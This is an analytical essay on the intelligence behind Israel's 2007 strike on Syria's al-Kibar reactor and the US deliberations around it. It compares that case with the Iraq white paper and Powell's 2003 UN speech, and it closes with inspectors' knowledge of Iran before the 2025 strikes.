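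The files included about three dozen colour photographs taken inside the building. They showed North Korean workers and a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea made plutonium for its bombs. The Syrian reactor was gas-cooled with a graphite core, the type France had refused to sell Iraq in the 1970s. It would run on natural uranium, so Syria did not need to enrich any. JTA reported that Hayden later told reporters the reactor would have made enough plutonium for one or two weapons within a year of reaching full operation.

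Mossad concluded that the reactor's only purpose was to make a bomb. Mossad's director, Meir Dagan, showed Olmert the photographs on 8 March and took them to Washington in April, although Abrams (2013) recalls in *Bombing the Syrian Reactor* that the Washington visit was in May.

### Looking for another explanation

Bush told his intelligence chiefs, "Gotta be secret, and gotta be sure." Hayden found the two orders hard to reconcile, because every expert he consulted was another person who might leak.

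The CIA first checked whether the photographs were genuine, because Dagan would not explain how Israel had obtained them. Its experts suspected that someone had altered the writing on a truck in one picture. But the others matched American satellite images of the site, and specialists at the Energy Department and elsewhere agreed that they were authentic.

Further evidence came in the spring of 2007, when Syria laid pipes for a massive cooling system down to the Euphrates. In a speech reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008), Hayden said that the pipes would have left little doubt even without the photographs. Analysts considered whether the building could be a conventional power station or a water treatment plant, and found that neither fitted the evidence. They also closely examined, but did not adopt, the idea that North Korea had built the reactor for its own use,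 to replace the one it had promised to shut down at Yongbyon.

The agencies then used two red teams, groups whose job is to test a conclusion independently or argue against it. According to Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, the CIA commissioned one team to show that the building was a reactor and the other to show that it was not. The first team was a single private analyst with a security clearance, who saw the pictures but did not know where the site was. Within days he answered, "That's a North Korean reactor."

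The second team came from the CIA's weapons centre, and Hayden told its members to prove that the building was something else. They spent a week considering whether it was for chemical weapons or missiles, or was even a private vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad. The alternative that best fitted the evidence was a fake reactor, perhaps built because Assad wanted someone to bomb it.

The second exercise was more useful because it showed how strained any other explanation of the photographs was. American and British agencies had not seriously tested the opposite case on Iraq. But both red teams relied on the Israeli photographs, and their agreement would have meant little if those had been forged, so the match with American satellite images was essential.

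### Hayden's four judgements

Hayden presented the results to Bush and his senior advisers at the White House on 17 June.

| Judgement | Confidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building is a nuclear reactor | High | Photographs, satellite images and cooling pipes |
| Syria and North Korea have cooperated on nuclear work for about ten years | High | Photographs of meetings between nuclear officials, visa applications and purchases |
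| North Korea built the reactor | Medium | Its likeness to Yongbyon, and North Korean workers at the site |
| The reactor is part of a weapons programme | Low | No other plausible use, but no sign of a reprocessing plant or warhead work |

The details about meetings, visas and purchases come from World Nuclear News' *US convinced of Syria's covert activity*. Accounts differ on the level of confidence in the third judgement. Doran's *Red Light, Green Light*, a review of Yaakov Katz's book on the raid, reports that Hayden had high confidence in it. But officials gave it medium confidence when they briefed Congress in April 2008, according to NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, and Hayden quoted that rating in 2011 without disputing it.

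Hayden explained the fourth judgement in a newspaper column, reprinted as Bangor Daily News' *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011). He wrote that he had told Bush the reactor *was* part of a weapons programme, because the CIA "could conceive of no alternative uses". He gave this judgement low confidence because the agency had not found the other essentials, such as a reprocessing plant or work on a warhead. A listener could easily have misunderstood "low confidence" to mean that he thought a weapons programme unlikely.

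How much the missing reprocessing plant should have lowered analysts' confidence depends on how likely they were to find one if Syria had a weapons programme. Suppose the reactor alone made them 90 percent sure of a programme. If they would have found a plant in only one in five such programmes at this stage, finding none lowers the probability to 88 percent. If they would have found a plant in four out of five, the probability falls to 64 percent.

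The first case is closer to Syria's situation. A state does not need to separate plutonium until its reactor has been running for a while, so Syria might not yet have built a reprocessing plant. In Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011), the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis wrote that he could not see why the failure to find reprocessing or fuel plants reassured anyone, since the agencies might not have known where they were. He pointed to a 1978 American government study on how a state might build a reprocessing plant quickly and in secret. Washington Examiner's *Correcting the Rewritten Record* compares Syria to a neighbour with a chassis, an engine block and a transmission in his garage, and argues that not seeing any spark plugs is no reason to conclude that he is probably not building a car.

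The missing reprocessing plant was better evidence about how soon Syria could have a bomb. Without one, Syria could run the reactor for years and all its plutonium would still be in the spent fuel.

### The argument in Washington

American officials considered several ways of stopping the reactor. Stealth bombers could destroy it, but CIA analysts expected Assad to respond with war. International pressure had forced his army out of Lebanon in 2005, and they thought he could not tolerate another humiliation. Commandos might not be able to carry enough explosives, and the Syrians might capture them. The CIA also looked at sabotage, which its deputy director, Stephen Kappes, thought unlikely to work. Hayden expected Assad to delay inspections endlessly if the United States gave its evidence to the IAEA instead.

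Hayden says the intelligence agencies recommended an ultimatum. The White House would publish the photographs and give Assad a few days or weeks to dismantle the reactor under inspection, and American aircraft would bomb it if he refused. The main weakness was that Assad could use the time to take some of the 7,000 Americans in Syria hostage.

Cheney wanted an American strike, arguing that it would show Syria, North Korea and Iran that the United States would not tolerate such projects. Bush had warned in October 2006 that he would hold North Korea fully accountable if it transferred nuclear weapons or material, and Cheney thought the threat would lose its force if the United States did not respond. This argument depended mainly on North Korea's role in the reactor, for which the intelligence was fairly strong, and less on whether Syria had a full weapons programme.

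Condoleezza Rice, by then secretary of state, opposed a strike. She feared a wider war involving Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group allied with Syria, and had lost confidence in Israel's military judgement after its war with Hezbollah in 2006. She was also trying to negotiate with North Korea over its own weapons and to arrange a Middle East peace conference. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, told a colleague half in jest that every administration gets one preemptive war against a Muslim country, and that this one had already fought its war. According to Katz, Rice and Gates were also reluctant to enter another conflict on the basis of Israeli intelligence.

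Bush decided against bombing, but accounts differ on why. In his memoir, which Ynet summarises, he wrote that bombing a country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". He also recalled telling Olmert that he could not justify an attack unless his agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program". Hayden remembers him concluding at the June meeting that "this is not imminent danger, and therefore, we will not do this". Zenko thinks Bush mainly worried that attacking another Muslim country would harm American interests in the Middle East.

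These reasons are compatible but distinct. The lack of imminent danger suggests there was still time, while the demand that the agencies call it a weapons programme concerns whether Syria was in fact pursuing weapons. The first reason is striking from Bush, because his national security strategies of 2002 and 2006 had argued against waiting for a threat to become imminent.

On 12 July Bush chose a version of the ultimatum. He would send an envoy to Assad, and the five permanent members of the Security Council would oversee the reactor's dismantling. Olmert rejected the plan by telephone the next morning and said that Israel would destroy the reactor itself. According to Katz, Bush answered, "We will not get in your way." Bush then told his staff to drop the diplomatic plan and keep silent. This angered Gates, who thought Israel was holding American policy hostage. Hayden had been "pretty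 comfortable" that Israel would strike if the United States did not.

### What the participants left out

Cheney's memoir revived the dispute in 2011. Woodward (2011), a journalist at The Washington Post, objected that Cheney had left out the team Hayden had assigned to work on the intelligence for months. Participants told Woodward that Hayden had presented his findings, including the low-confidence judgement, before Cheney argued for a strike. Cheney's omission makes the opposition to a strike look like timidity, although that opposition had at least some basis in the intelligence. Bush's memoir reports both the high confidence that the site was a reactor and the low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme.

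Abrams and colleagues replied that Woodward had left things out too. He had not mentioned that the CIA suspected three other sites of links to al-Kibar, or that the reactor "was not configured to produce electricity". They also pointed out that analysts had doubted any Syrian–North Korean nuclear cooperation until the photographs arrived, so low confidence had already proved misleading. They argued that Bush's advisers had few doubts about the reactor's purpose and disagreed mainly about what to do. Makovsky's account largely supports them on this, though he thinks the words "low confidence" deprived Bush of the political cover he needed.

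Woodward reported that Hayden told others he had worded his briefing to discourage a strike, because the intelligence was weak. Woodward also described a coin that CIA staff made after the raid, with a map of Syria and the words "No core/No war". Hayden answered that intelligence officers do not shape evidence to produce a policy. He said the slogan meant only that the reactor must never operate and that stopping it must not start a regional war. The Washington Examiner noted that he did not deny making the remark about his briefing.

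If Woodward is right, Hayden let his wish to prevent a war affect how he expressed his judgement. That would be a milder version of the mistake he was trying to avoid, which analysts made in 2002 when they let an approaching war affect how they expressed theirs. But Hayden did give Bush his actual opinion and the reason for his caution, whereas the public and much of Congress had not received such an explanation on Iraq.

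### Why Israel decided to strike

On the day Olmert first saw the photographs, before any American had checked them, he promised to destroy the reactor. The building's secrecy and design convinced Israeli leaders that it was meant for weapons. As a member of the NPT, Syria could have built a civilian reactor openly, under inspection, but it had hidden this one in the desert, with no power lines to carry electricity away. The U.S. government (2008) later told its embassies that the reactor was ill-suited to anything except making plutonium for weapons.

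This was much stronger evidence of a weapons programme than the evidence at Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had declared and that researchers could have used for other purposes. Syria would have had little reason to hide a civilian reactor behind false walls.

Yadlin said that Israeli military intelligence expected the reactor to start in about two months. Once it was running, bombing it could release radioactive material into the Euphrates, which flows into Iraq. The CIA thought Syria had finished construction by April 2007 and could start the reactor at any time, though weeks or months of testing were likely. Nobody had found the fuel or a plant to make it, so the deadline for a strike was uncertain.

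Israel also objected to the American plan because it required publicity. Once Assad knew that Israel had discovered the reactor, he could move in anti-aircraft guns or, as Abrams suggested, put a kindergarten next to it. By September about 2,000 people knew about al-Kibar, according to Katz, and any of them could have leaked the secret.

Dagan argued that Assad would not retaliate if Israel struck quietly and claimed no credit, because retaliating would mean admitting that he had broken the NPT. Israeli psychologists who had profiled Assad agreed. The military therefore planned a small raid that would leave Assad what officials called a "zone of denial". The United States could not easily have kept a strike secret, since Bush expected to have to explain one to Congress.

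Ehud Barak, who became defence minister in June, argued for delay. He feared a repeat of the 2006 war and wanted time to prepare Israel's northern forces for a Syrian response. He also told the security cabinet that a careful attack soon after the reactor started would not contaminate the river. If he was right, Israel could still strike after start-up and had more time than Olmert believed.

Olmert suspected that Barak had another motive. A commission was due to report on Olmert's conduct of the 2006 war, and Olmert thought Barak hoped the report would force him out and leave Barak to order the raid. Barak told Katz that Olmert was set on attacking and took little interest in the details. Both men had political reasons for their positions, and we can't tell from their accounts whether the river would have been safe.

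The cabinet held about half a dozen meetings over five weeks. On 5 September it voted to strike, with one minister abstaining. It left the timing to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni, and the three chose to strike that same night.

### The strike and the inspectors' findings

Shortly after midnight, Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tons of explosives on the reactor. At least ten workers died, and perhaps as many as three dozen. Syria announced that its air defences had driven off Israeli planes, and Assad later said they had hit an unused military building. He did not retaliate. Hayden conceded that Dagan, not the CIA's analysts, had been right about Assad.

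Syria cleared the wreckage, pushed much of a nearby hill over the remains and put up a new building there. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria refused to let them visit the three other suspect sites. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor, based on its size and layout, the water pumps and the uranium. The next month its board found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations and referred it to the Security Council. The United States had revealed its evidence in April 2008, but Israel did not admit to the raid until 2018.

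The inspectors made little further progress until 2024, when they took samples at three locations connected with the reactor. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that they found many uranium particles at one of them, some consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and in June 2025 the new government promised the agency unrestricted access.

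In July 2026, Syria told the IAEA about another hidden site (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*). In August, inspectors had to tear down walls there to reach the material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Of this, 55 tonnes were fuel rods that Syria had made itself (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). At al-Kibar, excavators had uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor.

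The IAEA also linked one of the three connected locations to "planned reprocessing activities", according to Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). It did not report that Syria had run a reprocessing plant or separated plutonium. The agency found no nuclear material at two other places it visited but was still awaiting sample results from them, according to Zappei's *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (2026).

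Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said that the reactor was "almost completed" and very efficient at making material for weapons, but that Syria's intentions "cannot be judged". On 9 September the agency's board declared Syria no longer in breach (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*). The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, said that much remained unknown about the reprocessing project and North Korea's part in it (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

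American analysts had not found a fuel plant in 2007, which was among the gaps that worried Hayden, but these discoveries show that Syria had one or soon would. The date Syria made the rods is not public. If they were ready by that September, the reactor could have started soon, and Israel's deadline was sound. Analysts may not have found a reprocessing plant because Syria had only planned one. Such a plan makes a weapons programme much more likely, since a country with no power reactors has little civilian use for separated plutonium, but the lack of a finished plant also suggests that a bomb was still years away.

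The raid left the fuel untouched, as the Osirak raid had. Yadlin said Israel expected any uranium to lose its value once the reactor was gone, and Syria seems never to have built another. Abrams later argued that Syria's civil war had vindicated the strike, because a reactor there would have been a terrible danger. The jihadist group Islamic State did hold the site from 2015 to 2017, but no one deciding in 2007 could have known that it would.

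### Whether Bush asked for too much

Bush's test was too strict if he meant that he needed direct evidence of reprocessing or warhead work before treating the reactor as part of a weapons programme. Syria would have needed the reactor before it needed reprocessing or a warhead. By the time that later work was visible, the reactor would probably have been running, and bombing it would have been much more dangerous. The test could therefore have ruled out a strike until it was no longer safe.

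Analysts made a much smaller inference about Syria's reactor than about Iraq's weapons, and they had strong evidence for it. A defender of Bush could answer that officials had reasoned in the same way about Iraq, asking why Saddam would obstruct inspectors if he had nothing to hide. But analysts had used Iraq's secrecy to infer that weapons existed, whereas in Syria they could see the reactor, had tested other explanations for it, and were inferring only its purpose.

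Bush still had good reasons to refuse. The threshold formula shows that the case for a strike depended heavily on the risk of war. Suppose that destroying a real weapons programme would avert 80 units of harm, that a war with Syria would do 100 units, and that the strike would do no other harm. If a strike has a 20 percent chance of starting a war, it is better than doing nothing when the probability of a weapons programme is above 25 percent. If the chance of war is 60 percent, the threshold rises to 75 percent. Above an 80 percent chance of war, no evidence about the reactor could justify an attack.

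The CIA expected a strike to lead to war and Dagan did not, so they could agree about the reactor and still disagree about bombing it. Israel also had more to fear from a Syrian bomb than the United States did, and could attack more quietly. These differences are enough to explain why the two governments reached opposite decisions on the same evidence, without either being careless about proof.

An ultimatum was also a reasonable alternative in July, provided it expired before Syria could fuel the reactor. It would have offered Assad a chance to give up the reactor without bloodshed, and his answer would have been informative. His stonewalling of the IAEA after 2007 suggests he would have tried to stall, though by then he no longer faced a threat of bombing. As Israel feared, a warned Assad could also have defended the site or filled it with civilians.

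The memory of Iraq led Bush to ask for more evidence than he needed to judge what the reactor was for, even as its start-up date approached. But he knew when he turned Olmert down that Israel would probably attack anyway, and he chose not to try to stop it, so he never had to decide whether to let the reactor start. In Israel, the date affected the timing of the strike more than the decision to strike, which Olmert had made in March.

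## Releasing intelligence to justify action: Powell in 2003 and the al-Kibar briefing of 2008

The United States kept quiet about al-Kibar until 24 April 2008, more than seven months after Israel bombed it. In Iraq's case, it released intelligence before the 2003 invasion. The CIA published a paper on Iraq's weapons in October 2002, a week before Congress voted on the use of force, and Colin Powell presented secret intelligence to the UN Security Council the following February. In both cases officials relied partly on sources they would not name. Powell's main claims about Iraqi weapons were false, while the IAEA later concluded that the building at al-Kibar was very likely a reactor.

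### What the public version left out

The CIA published the unclassified "white paper" on 4 October 2002, three days after the agencies finished their National Intelligence Estimate. Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two texts in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares them at greater length.

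| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, but "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred" tonnes |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy and State Departments doubt they are for centrifuges | "Some" specialists think they are for conventional weapons |
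| Small drones | Probably for germ weapons, but the Air Force thinks mainly for reconnaissance | "Most analysts" think probably for germ weapons |
| Germ attack on the United States | Probable if Saddam feared an attack that threatened his regime | Iraq could use germ weapons "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| When Saddam would use his weapons | Low confidence | Nothing |

The intelligence officer in charge of the white paper told the Senate committee that he had removed "we" for reasons of style, because he did not know whether the paper would carry any agency's name. This is a weak reason for removing the expressions of doubt as well, since officials had expressed uncertainty in a similar paper in 1998 with words such as "probably" and "apparently".

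Other officials said they had not named the dissenting agencies because Iraq might learn that rockets were a believable cover story for the tubes. But Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy in rockets, and the white paper already disclosed that some specialists thought the tubes were probably for conventional weapons. Iraq would have learned little more if the Energy Department had been named, while Americans would have learned that the government's own nuclear experts disagreed with the CIA.

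The agencies had a better reason for leaving out the judgements about Saddam's intentions. In *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, Tenet explained that they did not want to show Saddam how they expected him to act, though he agreed to declassify part of what they had written. The omission still mattered a great deal, because these judgements included the warning that an invasion might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

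Nobody has explained the phrase about the US homeland. A committee aide said in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* that Tenet and the official who oversaw the estimate did not know who had added it. Senator John Rockefeller, the committee's vice-chairman, said in the same article that the changes had all made Iraq look more dangerous. That is slightly too strong. The drafters consistently removed the agencies' doubts from the public version, but they also dropped some alarming claims, including, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, a judgement that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered germ weapons.

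Members of Congress could read the classified estimate before they voted, but the public could not compare the two versions until the White House released excerpts in July 2003, four months after the invasion began.

### How officials prepared Powell's speech

Powell's speech began in December 2002 as a CIA reply to Iraq's weapons declaration. The National Security Council found the first draft too thin. On 24 January it still thought the nuclear case was weak and asked for more material. Four days later, the intelligence officer who had written the draft learned that Powell would deliver it. Powell and his aides spent several days at CIA headquarters reviewing the text.

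A State Department official told the committee that Powell wanted every piece of intelligence corroborated, although two CIA staff had not heard of any rule against relying on a single source. The State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, graded the draft speech, giving up to five stars for a "smoking gun". On 31 January it listed 38 items as weak or unsubstantiated, and the drafters removed or changed 28 of them. On 3 February INR called the new draft "vastly improved" but listed seven remaining problems. The committee judged that the drafters dealt with three of them.

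The draft still often presented informants' stories as fact, with phrases such as "we know that". INR warned that in Iraq "multiple corroboration" did not guarantee that information was authentic. Two days later, Powell told the Council that "solid sources" supported every statement he made, according to the White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003). He introduced one group of claims as "facts, corroborated by many sources". They included a false death certificate for a scientist and the house arrest of a dozen experts, both of which INR had marked as weak.

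### What became of his claims

Powell said that a missile brigade had hidden rocket launchers and biological warheads in western Iraq, mostly in palm groves, and was to move them every one to four weeks. INR had objected to this claim in both of its reviews. Powell attributed it to "sources", but the agencies gave the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence only one report to support it, in which the biological agent was "unknown". The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992.

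Powell used satellite photographs to argue that Iraq was storing and moving chemical weapons. He pointed to a decontamination vehicle at the Taji munitions depot as one of the "sure signs" of a chemical bunker. INR had cautioned that these vehicles were water trucks, which a depot might need for ordinary reasons such as fire safety. Nine days after the speech, Blix told the Council that the two pictures Powell had compared were taken several weeks apart, and that the activity could just as easily have been routine.

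Powell paired a May 2002 photograph of another site, al-Musayyib, with an informant who, he said, had confirmed that Iraq moved chemical weapons there "at that time". The informant's report covered August to November, so the two sources agreed on the place but not the date, which weakened the claim considerably. Powell also said that Iraq had scraped off the topsoil to hide traces of chemicals. The image analysts had written that depots commonly do this to prevent fires, though it could also hide evidence. The Iraq Survey Group found no credible sign that Iraq had made chemical weapons after 1991.

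A third set of photographs showed trucks at a vaccine institute two days before inspections resumed. Powell said analysts almost never saw such activity there. One analyst who had studied earlier pictures thought it was routine, and several colleagues agreed. The analyst responsible for the site disagreed. Their agency had no independent way to settle the dispute, and nobody told Powell about it.

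Powell was more open about the aluminium tubes. He admitted that experts disagreed about them, but said that Iraq's specifications were far stricter than those the United States required for "comparable rockets". INR had told the drafters that an American rocket, the Mark 66, used the same alloy and had similar tolerances. The CIA preferred to compare the tubes with a less precise rocket. Powell also said that Iraq had tried to buy a plant to make magnets of the same weight as those in its old centrifuges. The Energy Department later told the committee that the old magnets of that weight were made of a different, stronger alloy. After the war the Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

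One of Powell's claims was false even though he reported the intelligence accurately. He said sources had reported that Saddam had recently authorised commanders to use chemical weapons, and argued that Saddam would not give such orders if he had no weapons. The committee confirmed that the agencies had received such reports. But Iraq had no chemical weapons stockpile, so either the informants were wrong or Saddam had authorised commanders to use weapons they did not have.

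### The warning about the mobile laboratories

Powell's most vivid claim was that Iraq had germ factories mounted on trucks and railway wagons. He showed drawings of them based on informants' descriptions and cited four sources, mainly the defector Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*, the State Department's reviewers did not challenge the basic claim.

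On 4 February, the day before the speech, a Defense Department employee working at the CIA emailed the deputy head of the agency's Iraq task force to question three of the sources. He had met Curveball in 2000, and believed he was still the only American official to have done so. He wrote that Curveball's handlers had been trying to find out whether Curveball was who he claimed to be. He also doubted the second source, and pointed out that the fourth had been "deemed a fabricator". An officer who knew of the Pentagon's earlier warning about the fourth source attended two meetings about the speech, but did not realise that the draft cited that source.

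The deputy head invited the employee over to talk, but wrote that the war was "going to happen regardless" of anything Curveball had said, and that the people in charge were probably not very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. The employee remembered being told at their meeting that the speech was too far along to change. The deputy head later said that he had been trying to calm a friend, that he knew of the war plans only from newspapers, and that the CIA's analysts had already heard these doubts many times. Powell learned of the doubts only in 2004, when Tenet told him that they would appear in the Senate report.

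If the deputy head was right that the doubts were old, he might have ignored them even with months to consider them. But he also told his friend that the doubts would make no difference, because the war was coming anyway. His email is some of the clearest evidence that believing time had run out lowered the standard of proof for Iraq.

Powell also used the claim about mobile laboratories to argue against further inspections. He said that Iraq had perhaps 18 of these trucks and asked how long inspectors would need to find even one. The implication was that if inspectors could not find the weapons, there was little reason to give them more time. The claim was one of his least reliable, and the inspections might have shown that Iraq's weapons did not exist.

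The speech did not persuade most of the governments it was aimed at. Cirincione (2003) wrote the same day, in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat*, that Powell had shown Iraq was deceiving inspectors, but that most nations had heard nothing new that made the danger urgent enough to justify an invasion.

### The al-Kibar briefing

On 24 April 2008 American officials briefed congressional committees about al-Kibar, and then reporters on the condition that they not name the speakers. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) is the transcript of the press briefing. The officials showed a video that included photographs taken inside the building during construction. One showed the reactor vessel's network of cooling pipes before builders had installed the steel liner. Another showed the top of the vessel, with its pattern of openings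 for control rods and fuel, next to a picture of the same part of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor, which looked very similar.

Officials also explained how they knew that the photographs came from al-Kibar. Analysts had matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls with satellite images, and had traced a ventilation duct from inside the building to the window where it came out. When Syria blew up the ruins in October 2007, it accidentally exposed heavy concrete structures where the photographs suggested that the reactor vessel and heat exchangers would be. This was especially useful because someone who forged the photographs could not have put the concrete there.

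The evidence about North Korea was weaker. Officials showed an undated photograph of Chon Chibu, who ran the fuel plant at Yongbyon, with the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission in front of a car with Syrian number plates. It showed that the two men had met in Syria, but not that North Korea had built the reactor. Officials pointed out that only North Korea had built reactors of this type in the previous 35 years. That September, Jeffrey Lewis objected on Arms Control Wonk that Yongbyon was largely a copy of earlier designs, so Syria might have done more of the work alone than the Americans assumed.

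The officials gave reporters the same confidence levels that Hayden had given Bush, including low confidence that the reactor belonged to a weapons programme. When reporters asked about a reprocessing plant, one official said there was none near al-Kibar and agreed that the reactor made no sense without one. The officials had nothing to share about where Syria would get its uranium. Crail noted in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* that, without a known source of fuel, it was unclear when the reactor could have started full operation.

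The term "low confidence" puzzled the reporters, and one asked whether the United States had told the Israelis about it. An official replied that it meant the agencies had less evidence, not that they were less sure. The distinction is reasonable, since a conclusion can be very likely and still rest on a few facts. But the officials could have made it clearer by stating separately how likely they thought a weapons programme was and how much evidence they had.

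The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008), released the same day, left out the confidence levels and said the administration had "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. This was firmer than the briefing but did not claim that Syria had a weapons programme. Reporters heard both versions that day, whereas in 2002 the public had only the white paper.

### The seven-month delay

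Officials said they had kept quiet to avoid a war. They feared that Assad might feel obliged to retaliate if the United States confirmed the strike, but by the time of the briefing they thought that danger had receded. They also hoped the disclosure would push North Korea to give a fuller account of its nuclear work in the talks then under way, and increase the pressure on Iran and Syria. The 2008 briefing was therefore also meant to persuade, although not to win support for an attack.

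Syria's ambassador in London, Sami al-Khiyami, dismissed the evidence as a story invented to put pressure on North Korea, according to MEED's *Washington launches fresh claims over Syrian nuclear plant*. The officials had admitted that such pressure was one of their motives for releasing the evidence, but that doesn't mean they invented it.

Many members of Congress complained that they should have heard much earlier. The administration had told only 22 senior members in September and October 2007. Two of them, the Republicans Peter Hoekstra and Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, argued in The Wall Street Journal in October that all their colleagues should have the information.

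Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, was angrier. In October 2007 the agency had said that it knew of no secret Syrian reactor and had asked governments to share any information they had. The United States gave the agency its evidence only on the day of the briefing. In an IAEA statement (2008), ElBaradei deplored the delay and said that Israel's use of force had undermined "the due process of verification". UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief dispatches team to Syria* (2008) reports that in June he announced that inspectors would visit Syria, and regretted that Israel had used force before his agency had a chance "to establish the facts".

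Telling the IAEA before the strike would have risked warning Assad. After the strike that risk was gone, but the fear of Syrian retaliation was a reason to stay silent. Syria had demolished the building and buried the remains by late October 2007, so inspectors needed the information within weeks to see much of the reactor. Even then, Syria might have kept them out. The officials did not say when they decided the danger of war had passed, so it is hard to know how much of the seven-month delay that danger justifies.

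### Protecting sources and allowing a check

Governments have good reasons to hide their sources. An informant may be killed if his government identifies him, and an army that learns its radios are being monitored can change its codes. In 2003 Powell accepted some of that risk by playing recordings of intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers. But the Security Council could not judge Curveball, because it did not know who he was or how little access American intelligence officers had had to him.

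Powell could have told the Council more without identifying anyone. He could have said that a foreign service had kept American officers from questioning his main witness, or that his own department doubted some of the claims. The foreign service might have objected to the first disclosure, but the second would have put no source at risk.

Inspectors could have checked some of the intelligence in private. Powell told the Council that the United States was giving inspectors all the relevant information it could. A month later Tenet and Rice assured senators that inspectors had received information on every site of high or medium priority. The Senate committee later found this was untrue.

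Some claims were also much easier to test than others. The Mark 66 rocket's specifications were unclassified, and INR noted that the State Department planned to give them to the IAEA. Inspectors could then compare them with Iraq's tubes. They had no similar way to test a claim about trucks that might be anywhere in Iraq.

In 2008 officials refused to say who had taken the photographs or how the United States had got them. Reporters saw only some of the pictures and had to trust the officials about the rest. But specialists could compare the published pictures with what they knew of Yongbyon. The Institute for Science and International Security had published satellite photographs of al-Kibar in October 2007. Inspectors could also visit al-Kibar, where they found uranium particles despite Syria's efforts to remove the evidence.

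An outside check of the evidence is most useful before an attack, when it can still prevent a mistake, but that is also when governments have the strongest reasons for secrecy. Publishing the al-Kibar evidence early might have made the strike impossible. In Iraq, the United States was assembling its invasion force in full view, so it could have admitted its doubts about the evidence without giving up surprise, though it might have lost support for the war.

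### How Iraq affected the reception of the 2008 claims

Powell said in May 2004 that he had believed what the intelligence agencies gave him. The Lawrence Journal-World's *State Dept. warned of errors in case-for-war speech* reports that he answered "Sure" when asked whether the errors hurt American credibility. NTI reports that Syria pointed to the false claims about Iraq when the United States accused it of building a reactor.

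Syria's argument had some force, because official American presentations had become weaker evidence after Iraq. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country is hiding a reactor, and a 90 percent chance that American officials would make a convincing presentation if there were one. If the listener thinks the chance of such a presentation without a reactor is only 10 percent, seeing one raises the probability of a reactor to 90 percent. If, after Iraq, the listener puts that chance at 60 percent, the same presentation raises the probability only to 60 percent.

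The officials at the 2008 briefing knew about this problem. One said that they separated evidence from assessment because of "lessons learned". They admitted that they had found no reprocessing plant, which made their claim about a weapons programme less persuasive but gave listeners some reason to trust them about the reactor.

Distrust also had risks. Joseph Cirincione, who had rightly questioned the urgency of Powell's case, and ElBaradei both doubted in 2007 that al-Kibar was a reactor. Their doubts were reasonable when the public evidence was mainly leaks and satellite pictures of a plain building. The photographs from inside gave sceptics much more to judge for themselves, and the uranium that inspectors found was evidence that did not depend on the honesty of American or Israeli officials.

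## The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026: a short breakout time without a finding of intent

Iran had declared its main enrichment plants before Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025, and IAEA inspectors had measured the most highly enriched uranium made there. The dispute was over what Iran meant to do with that uranium. Eight months later both countries went to war with Iran again, and by then the inspectors no longer knew where the uranium was.

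### What inspectors knew before the strikes

In its 31 May report, the IAEA (2025) estimated that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, compared with 274.8 kilograms in February. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 245 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly ten times what the agency counts as enough for a bomb. Iran had added roughly one bomb's worth a month since February. No other country without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to that level.

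Most of the work of enriching Iran's 60 percent uranium to weapons grade was already done. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium enriched to 60 percent has two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235. On 10 June 2025, General Michael Kurilla, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, told a Senate committee that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb in about a week, and enough for up to ten bombs in three weeks.

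A usable weapon would take longer. In FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said Iran would need several more months to make even a crude device. Another analyst thought a deliverable weapon could take several months to more than a year.

Inspectors knew much less about Iran's centrifuges. Iran had removed the agency's monitoring equipment, and the agency had been unable to track centrifuge production for more than four years. It could not rule out that Iran had put some of the machines in a hidden plant.

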